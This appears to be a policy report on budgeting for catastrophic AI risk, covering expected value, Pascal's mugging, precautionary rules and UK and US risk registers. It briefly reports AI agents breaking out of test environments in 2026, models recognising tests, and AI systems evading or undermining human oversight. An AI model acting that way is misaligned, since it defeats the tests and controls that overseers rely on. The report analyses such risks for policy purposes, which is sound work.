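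Physicists had theoretical reasons to think the true probability was far lower. But *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines the safety case for Europe's Large Hadron Collider, warns that such arguments could be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then at least 1 in 10 million, however small a figure the physicists calculated.

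If officials always reasoned like this, anyone could stop a project just by suggesting that it might cause extinction. Phillips-Robins notes that this problem is sometimes called Pascal's mugging.

### What each way out costs

A government could accept recklessness and fund whatever has the highest expected value. Anyone who described a big enough disaster could then sway its spending. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. A finance ministry that reasoned this way could never finish comparing ordinary programmes, because somebody could always propose another with a remote chance of an infinite benefit.

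Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off prevents this, but it makes the cut-off absurdly important. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a chance just above it of saving one person counts for more than a chance just below it of saving everyone. Small chances above the cut-off can also still dominate, because a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough benefit outweighs any given certain benefit.

A limit on how bad an outcome can count as being works like Weitzman's floor and has the same weakness. Suppose an official sets the limit so that a billion deaths count as 99% as bad as eight billion, and a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a 50% chance of happening. A programme that would save seven billion of them if it happened would then be worth no more than one that lowered the chance to 49.5%, a conclusion few people would accept.

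A budget office would also find it hard to give up transitivity, because it needs a consistent ranking to divide its money. In practice, Bayesian shrinkage handles many of the strangest cases, because an official can give less credence to more extravagant claims.

### Whether AI estimates are small enough

Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, from 0.1% to 10%, are much too high for fanaticism to be a good reason to dismiss it. Even 0.1% over a century is 100 times Posner's figure for the risk from particle accelerators over the same period.

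The chance that one programme prevents the catastrophe can be far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion of AI research would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 65,000. At the same ratio, a $10 million grant would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 65 million, which nobody could measure.

That figure is tiny mostly because the grant is a small part of a larger effort. A thousand such grants would together have to achieve 1 in 65,000, so it makes more sense to judge the effort as a whole. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is difficult to reject mainstream projects for protecting the long-term future because their chance of success is tiny without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance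 of success is one in a quadrillion.

The problem is also much milder for an analyst who counts only people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, so a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving everyone is worth 0.000008 of a life. If the devil started with one life saved and offered more lives instead of more years, he would run out of people after about ten swaps, when the probability would still be above 0.99. An argument for AI spending becomes fanatical only when it combines a tiny chance of success with a vast number of future lives, and Shulman and Thornley's argument does not.

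### Several catastrophes at once

A government that has settled on a probability and a value for every risk can still choose the wrong programmes. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of present and future consumption that society would give up to prevent it. For large catastrophes, the share society would give up to prevent several together is not the sum of the shares it would give up to prevent each one alone.

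In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Utility is −1/C, and total welfare is utility today plus utility later. If society does nothing, consumption is 1 today and 0.25 later, so welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Preventing one catastrophe raises later consumption to 0.5. To find the most that society would pay for this, w, set welfare after payment equal to welfare without the programme:

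−(1 + 2) / (1 − w) = −5, so w = 40%

For both catastrophes together, the equation is:

−(1 + 1) / (1 − w) = −5, so w = 60%

Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes alone, but only 60%, not 80%, to prevent both. Further sacrifices hurt more after it has given up the first 40%.

Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each programme passes a separate cost-benefit test, because 40% is more than 35%. But the combined results are:

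| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing one and living with the other, even though the two are identical.

Preventing catastrophes in order of seriousness can also lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society can prevent only one, the first is the best choice. Preventing all three is better than preventing only the first, but preventing just the second and third is best.

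Small programmes can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces a large number of small catastrophes, would pay up to 2% of consumption to prevent each one, and can do so for 1.5%. It should prevent 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, but only six if its risk aversion is 4.

Other dangers can also make protection more valuable. If only one of the two catastrophes in the worked example existed, society would pay 33% to prevent it instead of 40%. The second threat makes people poorer in future, so each remaining bit of consumption matters more. This doesn't apply to a second threat that would kill everyone. If a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing extinction by AI is worth about 10% less, because people are less likely to survive to benefit.

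Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works when programmes are few and small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of US GDP a year, so officials can largely ignore these effects when assessing it. Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP is large enough for them to matter. Even if his figure for AI were right, a government couldn't simply add a similar share for pandemics and another for nuclear war.

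## Precautionary rules and what they recommend

An official who cannot defend any probability of catastrophe cannot complete an expected-value calculation. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this as a major blind spot in the White House's reviews of new regulations. The main alternative is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before anyone has established its probability. The mildest versions only rule out certain excuses for delay, while the strictest would have a government stop a dangerous activity whatever the odds.

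### The official versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. Where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. If applied to AI, this modest rule would stop a finance minister from refusing money for a testing centre just because nobody had proved the danger, but she could still refuse if she thought the centre was poor value.

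The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a stricter version, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under their wording, officials should take precautions once an activity threatens health or the environment, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. An AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

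The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives officials more detailed guidance. They should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If the danger remains uncertain, their measures must be proportionate to the level of protection they want, and they must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, giving health more weight than money. The measures are provisional, but how long they last depends on scientific progress, not necessarily on a deadline. The Commission rejects zero risk as a goal, though it accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

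The European version of the precautionary principle includes a cost-benefit test, though many people expect precaution to replace such tests. The European Commission also comes close to calling for public spending. It counts a decision to fund research as a possible precautionary measure, and in discussing provisional measures under world trade rules on food safety, it writes that governments should not use budget constraints to excuse long delays in getting results. But it doesn't explain how to calculate the amount to spend. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, companies pay for the evidence because they cannot sell a product until they have done the scientific work.

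### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two offers: one leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the $50 offer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, points out in *‘We simply do not know’* (Sunstein, 2024) that the $100 offer might be better if the chance of being shot were 1 in 10 million.

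As a general rule for regulators, maximin is "a terrible idea", according to Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, and it has played no formal role in American regulation. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, limits it to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little for anything they could gain beyond the minimum that precaution secures.
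- Without precaution, they face outcomes they cannot accept.

In earlier work he added that the threat must be realistic.

Sunstein objects that the condition about gains makes the rule trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they don't need a principle to justify doing so. Gardiner replies that people can care little about a loss even when it is large in dollars. Suppose the world could rule out catastrophic climate change, and guarantee everyone a decent life, by waiting two more years for purely luxury goods. The delay would cost an enormous amount of money, but people might reasonably care little about what they gave up.

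AI doesn't fit these conditions well. Governments would give up little to fund a testing programme, but it wouldn't secure an acceptable minimum, because the catastrophe could still happen. A worldwide halt to advanced AI might secure that minimum, but people would lose medical and economic benefits they care about a great deal.

Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that governments should take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result, so only the third is a reason to abandon expected value.

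### Minimax regret

Minimax regret takes some account of what people give up by being careful, which maximin ignores. For each possible state of the world, an analyst finds the best available option and works out how much worse every other option would be. That difference is the regret, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Maximin and minimax regret can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, fail, or make no difference because the lake will recover anyway. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm the chemical does to land animals as −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But if treatment would have saved the lake, leaving it alone turns out 7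 worse than treating it, whereas treating it is never more than 5 worse than leaving it alone. Minimax regret therefore favours treatment. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, whereas other writers prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose a government is choosing between doing nothing about AI, paying for a testing programme and halting the development of advanced AI. The losses below are invented and include the cost of each policy.

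| Option | Loss if the danger is real ($ billion) | Loss if it is absent ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100,000 | 0 |
| Testing programme | 80,010 | 10 |
| Halt | 12,000 | 2,000 |

The programme costs $10 billion and prevents a fifth of the damage. The halt costs $2 trillion and prevents nine-tenths of it.

Under maximin, the official compares the worst figure for each option, which is 100,000 for doing nothing, 80,010 for the programme and 12,000 for the halt, and chooses the halt. Under minimax regret, she subtracts the best figure in each column from the others. The largest regrets are 88,000 for doing nothing, 68,010 for the programme and 2,000 for the halt, so she chooses the halt again. Neither rule uses probabilities, so she would make the same choice if the chance of real danger were one in a billion.

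An expected-value calculation does need the probability, p:

Do nothing: 100,000 × p

Testing programme: 10 + 80,000 × p

Halt: 2,000 + 10,000 × p

The programme has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 20,000 × p exceeds 10, or when p is above 0.05%. The halt has a lower expected loss than the programme when 70,000 × p exceeds 1,990, or when p is above about 2.8%. Above this second threshold, all three rules lead to the same choice. At lower probabilities, precaution can be expensive. If p is 1%, the expected loss is $810 billion with the programme and $2.1 trillion with the halt, so an official who insists on the halt accepts $1.29 trillion in extra expected losses to improve the worst case.

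Neither maximin nor minimax regret ever selects the testing programme, because the programme leaves most of the damage in place. An argument for a testing budget based purely on the worst case is therefore an argument for a halt. An expected-value argument suits the budget request better, and it doesn't need a precise probability. The programme is the best choice at any probability between 0.05% and 2.8%, a range that includes the LEAP experts' median of 0.3% by 2030 and the Forecasting Research Institute sceptics' 0.12% by 2100. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis when officials can defend a range but no single figure.

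If the halt cost more than about $35 trillion, minimax regret would favour the programme instead. Maximin would still favour the halt until its cost passed $70 trillion.

### Looking for options that hold up

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single formula captures precaution, and draws on the varied practices of navigators. Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, is similarly flexible. Analysts test each option against hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails, then redesign it and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

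Some AI planners take a similar approach, using far fewer futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, for example, offers five scenarios for stress-testing policies, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion.

In the invented example, redesign could mean testing first and halting only if the tests find a danger. Suppose the $10 billion pays for tests that catch a real danger half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the danger is real, the loss is 12,010 when the tests catch it and 100,010 when they miss it, for an average of 56,010. If the danger is absent, the loss is 10. This plan has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.02% and 4.3%, a wider range than the original programme's.

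The analyst would then look for the plan's weak point, which is the quality of its tests. If the tests caught fewer than about 23% of real dangers, the plan would do worse than the original programme. This threshold gives a government something specific to check, especially as models are getting better at recognising tests.

### When caution is dangerous too

Phillips-Robins rejects precautionary rules for extreme risks, partly because both acting and not acting may risk catastrophe. For example, research on new pathogens might start a pandemic, but it might also help stop one. AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases, so a rule against taking catastrophic risks would forbid both building AI and refusing to build it.

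People who oppose slowing AI make several versions of this argument. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, lists among the major risks both economic and military decline from adopting AI slowly and people's gradual loss of control over decisions from adopting it too much.

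Adding such a danger to the example changes the result. Suppose that in a third future AI is safe and would have stopped a terrible pandemic, so the loss is 120,000 with a halt, 0 with no action and 10 with the testing programme. The halt now has the worst outcome in the table, and both maximin and minimax regret favour the programme, however unlikely that future is. The addition affects expected value much less. If the new scenario has a probability of 0.1%, the point at which the halt becomes the best choice rises only from 2.8% to 3.0%.

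Defenders of precaution answer that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. In the historical cases they cite, such as asbestos, waiting for proof did much more harm than early regulation would have. For AI, the strongest reason to expect such an imbalance is that most of the benefits would still be available after a delay. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* argues that there is no hurry to develop molecular nanotechnology, because if it works, people can have it for billions of years. On this view, even an expected-value calculation favours going slowly.

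That reply leaves out the people who would die while waiting for a cure. Delay could therefore do great harm, though the harm would match a global catastrophe only if AI would have prevented another disaster of that size during the delay. A country that halted alone might also leave the lead to a less careful rival, in which case the halt would not provide the protection assumed in the table. These are good arguments against a long or unilateral halt, but not against spending on tests or emergency planning. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, even treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national AI strategy.

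### Thresholds and amounts

Defenders of precautionary rules usually require a threat to be plausible, so that the rules don't call for action against every imaginable disaster. Phillips-Robins replies that this requirement reintroduces probabilities. An official might accept a 0.01% risk of a nuclear plant accident but not a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory. Setting such thresholds requires numerical estimates, and an official who has them might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

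The philosopher Hopster notes that other writers call the plausibility requirement an "anti-paranoia" or "de minimis" requirement. The bioethicist David Resnik answers objections like Phillips-Robins's by arguing that scientists can judge plausibility without a probability. They can ask whether a threat is consistent with what they know, whether there is a precedent and whether anyone can explain how it would happen. By this standard, AI agents breaking out of a test environment is a plausible threat, because it happened in July 2026. An AI takeover has no precedent, and the case that it is plausible rests on explanations of how it would happen. Resnik's criteria could help an agency decide which dangers to study, but they are much less useful for deciding how much to spend, since a plausible threat can have a probability of 5% or one in a million.

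Phillips-Robins's most practical objection is that the precautionary principle "can say little more than 'Do something!'" If the halt were politically impossible, an official who followed maximin would choose the testing programme in the example at any price below $20 trillion, and one who followed minimax regret would choose it at any price below $10 trillion. Neither limit would help a finance ministry decide whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion.

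Maximin can even favour doing nothing. The table treats the losses under each policy as certain, but the halt's figure of 12,000 could also be an average: $2 trillion for the halt itself, plus a 10% chance that the $100 trillion catastrophe happens anyway. The halt's worst outcome would then be a loss of 102,000, compared with 100,010 for the programme and 100,000 for doing nothing. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, where policies can reduce the danger but none can rule out the worst case. To avoid this result, an official must consider how likely each policy is to fail.

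Sunstein adds that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for very bad events that are 90% likely. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise.

The best way for precautionary rules to set spending amounts is to keep the probabilities and give bad outcomes extra weight. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is ambiguity-aversion, which means acting as if the odds were unfavourable when there is no sharp probability. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when the odds are known. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. It also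 suits budgeting better than strict maximin, because it can give the worst case a large weight and still count other outcomes.

### Precaution in safety law and AI rules

British safety law has used a rule of this kind since 1949. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a mine roadway had collapsed and killed a worker, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been "reasonably practicable" to support the roadway. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer could leave out the precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 also uses the phrase "reasonably practicable", and it requires an accused employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

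The law does not define how much disproportion is gross. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, cites factors suggested at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. At a factor of 10, an employer should spend up to £10 million on a precaution that would prevent £1 million of expected harm.

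In the invented AI example, a factor of 10 lowers both thresholds tenfold. The testing programme becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.005% and the halt at about 0.28%. The LEAP median of 0.3% by 2030 would then be just enough to justify the halt. Unlike maximin, this rule lets an official reject the halt at lower probabilities, and it limits what she should pay for the programme. But someone has to choose the factor, and that choice can affect the decision as much as the estimate of the danger.

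The gross disproportion test affects spending mainly by making employers pay for safety. Some employers are public bodies, as the nationalised Coal Board was, so the test can affect public spending too. It does not require ministers to fund research or testing.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names the precautionary principle as important for large-scale risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Companies that sign are expected to consider where AI development is heading as well as what current models can do. They must also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and hold back any model that doesn't meet them. The companies cover the cost of complying, and the code gives no public body a budget.

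California's 2025 law on frontier AI doesn't depend on a numerical probability either. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers pay to write and publish their safety plans, and large ones can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 put the burden of proof on regulation. It presented AI as a race that the United States had to win and told agencies to remove rules that hindered development. It also asked CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, though the plan itself provided no money for that work.

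## How national risk registers rank AI against other dangers

A government that has chosen a rule for dealing with AI still has to decide whether to fund work on AI risks ahead of work on floods, pandemics or power cuts. British officials compare such dangers in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publish a version as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks. AI has no score of its own, because the government classes it as a long-term problem and analyses it separately.

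### From a proposed risk to a place on the matrix

Officials choose the risks after consulting departments, scientists, industry and other outside experts. A lead department is then responsible for assessing each risk and making sure that response and recovery plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). After the Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the country's preparations, the Cabinet Office began to co-lead work on emergencies that would affect the whole system. The departments kept their role, according to the UK government's update on its response to the inquiry.

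The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register's entries as risks that are realistic possibilities with a national impact, but it gives no minimum probability or death toll for inclusion.

The department responsible for a risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the risk that planners prepare for, and leaves out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* describes a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill and kills 2.5% of those infected, or up to 840,000 people. The department scores the likelihood of that scenario, not of pandemics in general.

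It then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 guide, and the impact examples come from the 2025 register.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
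| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact bands seem unchanged in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" risk, scored 3 in the new edition, means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

When departments score a risk's impact, they consider essential services, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations as well as deaths and money. They focus mainly on effects within the UK, even when the disaster happens abroad. An impact score of 5 is labelled "catastrophic", which can mean just over 1,000 deaths, whereas the LEAP forecasts of AI risk used the same word for more than 800 million deaths.

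The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The same score can therefore mean different yearly risks. A 10% chance scores 4 over either period, but it works out to about 2% a year over five years and about 5% a year over two.

For malicious acts, departments weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. It is unclear whether this method would suit an AI system that escaped human control, since the system might behave like an attacker even if no human attacker were involved.

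Expert panels, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's work, looking for inconsistent scores and missing evidence. Finally, officials plot the risk on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact. In the 2025 register, lines extending from each point showed how uncertain the scores were. Officials also grouped some of the most sensitive risks and plotted only the average of each group.

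### Where AI sits

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuing problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The register included both until 2020, but the government then removed chronic risks, mainly to make the document more useful to emergency planners. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, published with the 2023 edition, discussed AI as a chronic risk alongside climate change, resistance to antibiotics and organised crime. The 2025 edition also listed AI as a chronic risk.

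In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 long-term problems. It considered probabilities less useful for these problems because they are so widespread and long-lasting. It reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how each risk could make others worse.

The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks, an AI arms race and the use of AI to design bioweapons, but does not mention people losing control of AI. The method may also discourage attention to extreme outcomes. The advice for organisations running their own workshops warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggests steering the discussion back if it heads to either extreme, though it also recommends starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable.

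Other parts of the government take loss of control seriously. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said his organisation needed to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight, according to the House of Lords Library. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. He gave no scores for them and did not say they would move to the national register.

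The government announced seven new risks that July. Defence Online says they include cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems, a large-scale digital failure, and interference in the democratic process. AI appears mainly as a tool that makes cyberattacks faster, more efficient and easier for unskilled attackers, and is not itself the hazard in any of these risks.

The government gave each of the three new cyberattacks a 5–25% chance of happening within two years and a "moderate" impact. The likelihood score depends partly on attackers' capability, so the break-in during UK AISI's December test is a good reason to revisit those figures. Officials can do so before the next edition because they now update the classified assessment on a rolling basis.

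The chronic label fits some AI dangers better than others. The House of Lords Library describes a passive route to loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising AI because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. That is a chronic problem by the government's definition. In the active route, an AI system works to undermine human control. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a discrete event that requires a response within hours, so a much worse version would belong with the acute risks.

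### What the label changes

An acute risk has a lead department, a worst-case scenario and two scores, and it becomes part of the government's emergency planning. Officials combine the scenarios into planning assumptions, then test national response capabilities against them. They examined 23 capabilities in 2026. Local emergency planners also use the classified assessment. For the most serious risks, the Cabinet Office is setting up independent panels to examine the government's plans.

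Departments are supposed to respond to chronic risks through ordinary policy, such as new laws or research programmes. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists possible responses, including UK AISI's testing, but warns that these may not represent current policy. The government plans to publish another edition before the end of this Parliament. Each time a department updates its assessment of an acute risk it owns, it must show how chronic risks, including AI, could affect that risk.

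That requirement gives AI some influence on emergency planning. For example, the health department could raise its estimate of the chance of a pandemic if AI made bioweapons easier to design. But planners would have no specific scenario to rehearse for an AI disaster that resembled none of the existing entries. The government responds that it prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, whatever the cause. This approach works well for an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, but it helps less if responders need to shut down copies of an AI system running in several countries.

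Neither the acute nor the chronic label comes with funding, but the acute label gives a department a better argument for it, because officials can compare a written scenario with the staff and equipment available and ask the Treasury to pay for what is missing. A department responsible for a chronic risk has to argue for funding through general policy, as the science department does for UK AISI.

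### What the top impact score hides

The highest impact band has no upper limit. In the 2026 edition, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they share a cell of the matrix. Officials raised the impact score for water after finding that a failure would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. The higher score may well be right, but the matrix doesn't show that the pandemic scenario involves hundreds of thousands of deaths.

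The table shows how AI would rank if officials gave it an entry based on the LEAP experts' median, a 0.3% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It assumes that the UK would also lose a tenth of its population, or about 6.7 million people. It compares AI with the official pandemic scenario, the 2025 register's scenario for an outbreak of a new infectious disease, and a hypothetical industrial accident.

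| Danger | Chance within about five years | UK deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 5–25% | 500 | 4 | 4 | 25–125 |
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 840,000 | 4 | 5 | 42,000–210,000 |
| Industrial accident | 0.3% | 1,500 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 6,700,000 | 2 | 5 | 20,100 |

The AI catastrophe and the industrial accident fall in the same cell of the risk matrix, though one has more than 4,000 times as many expected deaths as the other.

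The scores can also put dangers in the wrong order. Each step on the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by about five, and each step on the impact scale does the same for deaths, so it makes sense to add the two scores. The outbreak gets 4 + 4 = 8 and the AI catastrophe gets 2 + 5 = 7. The outbreak therefore seems more serious, although it has at most 125 expected deaths and the AI catastrophe has 20,100.

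The error occurs because the impact scale ends at 5. If officials kept multiplying each band's upper limit by five, a score of 5 would cover up to 5,000 deaths, 6 up to 25,000, 7 up to 125,000 and so on. The pandemic would score 9 for impact, the AI catastrophe 10 and the death of everyone in the country 11. The totals would then be 13 for the pandemic, 12 for the AI catastrophe and 8 for the outbreak, which is the same order as their expected deaths. Adding six bands would make the matrix less tidy but solve most of this problem.

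They wouldn't make the 0.3% more reliable. Between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, the likelihood score would range from 1 to the border between 2 and 3. But that is a reason to show the uncertainty, as the 2025 matrix already did for other risks, rather than give AI no score.

Extra bands also wouldn't help if the department left the worst outcomes out of its scenario. An official asked for a "reasonable" worst case for AI could describe a cyberattack that kills 300 people and exclude anything larger as highly unlikely. The entry would then have an impact score of 4, which wouldn't reflect the larger catastrophes.

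*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give identical ratings to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two. Cox found that when the most frequent hazards tend to be the least severe, matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Natural disasters often follow that pattern, with many small floods for every enormous one. He also concluded that the categories alone are not enough to allocate money effectively, partly because they leave out the cost of reducing each risk.

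The 2026 guide is more optimistic about standard scales, which it says let planners compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions. This is reasonable for emergency planning. A hospital manager needs to know which kinds of disaster to prepare for, and may be able to use the same generators and staff rota for several of them. A coarse score is much less suitable for deciding whether to spend £10 million or £1 billion on preventing one of those disasters.

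A House of Lords committee criticised the British process in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), partly because it gave too little attention to unlikely but very severe events and looked only a short way ahead. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* acknowledges that the committee's inquiry informed a later review of the government's methods. In that review, officials extended the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five and removed chronic risks. The top impact band still has no upper limit. Another review, now under way, will consider using several scenarios for each risk, which could bring back some of the unlikely but extreme outcomes. The changes should take effect from 2027.

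### The American assessment

The United States has an assessment specifically for the largest disasters, required by the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress passed the Act in December 2022 as part of a defence authorization law. The Act covers events severe enough to set back human civilisation worldwide, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and accidents or attacks involving new technologies.

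Congress assigned the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The assessors had to give such estimates for each threat only where feasible and credible. That condition matters for AI because any probability would depend heavily on expert judgment.

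RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, includes a chapter on AI. The assessment considered AI both as a danger in itself and as something that could make other catastrophes more likely. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade.

The American and British documents group AI with very different risks. RAND compared it with nuclear war and asteroids over a period of decades, whereas the *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists it with fraud, plant pests and skills shortages. The RAND report at least lets American officials see AI alongside dangers of the size that worries the LEAP forecasters. The British process has a different advantage, which is that officials repeat it continually and a named department is accountable for each acute risk.

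### From score to budget

Neither country appears to have published a rule for setting budgets according to a risk's rank. The closest thing in Britain is one of the three objectives in the Resilience Action Plan, which is to assess the country's resilience in order to "target interventions and resources effectively". The Cabinet Office also wants to identify "spend-to-save" investments, which cost money now but avoid larger losses later. The register's published method explains how a department scores a risk, but it doesn't use that score to set a budget. Funding still depends on bargaining between departments and the Treasury.

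The American law doesn't provide that step either. It required an assessment and a strategy for protecting civilians, but it was an authorization and provided no money for either.

National risk rankings and local priorities are only loosely connected, even inside the British health service. In March 2026 the board of NHS England, which runs the service in England, asked how its emergency preparations matched its own risk registers. Cyber risk appeared on one of those registers but pandemics did not, according to NHS England's *Risk management*. Staff explained that the national register guides their emergency planning, while NHS England's registers cover risks to the organisation.

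Many businesses make little use of the national ranking. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, reports that just over 40% of organisations use country or industry risk registers to look for future threats. Only 3.4% of practitioners surveyed named pandemics or other disease as a top concern, although a pandemic is one of the two most severe risks in the national register.

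High-scoring risks sometimes do receive funding. For instance, the government's 2026 pandemic strategy came with about £1 billion for health protection. But the many recent deaths from Covid-19 were reason enough for that spending, and no document shows that the risk score determined the amount.

Linking budgets directly to risk scores might do more harm than good unless officials changed the scores first. The scores measure the size of a risk and can miss how much a programme reduces it. If a vaccine programme cut the deaths in the pandemic scenario from 840,000 to 2,000, the impact score would still be 5. If another programme reduced the chance of a pandemic from 24% to 6%, the likelihood score would still be 4. A finance ministry that judged the programmes by these scores would conclude that neither had achieved anything.

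The choice of scenario creates a further difficulty. For pandemics, planners assume that neither government action nor changes in public behaviour slow the disease, so improving contact tracing or abolishing it wouldn't change the score.

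## Asteroids: a measurable risk with a survey target

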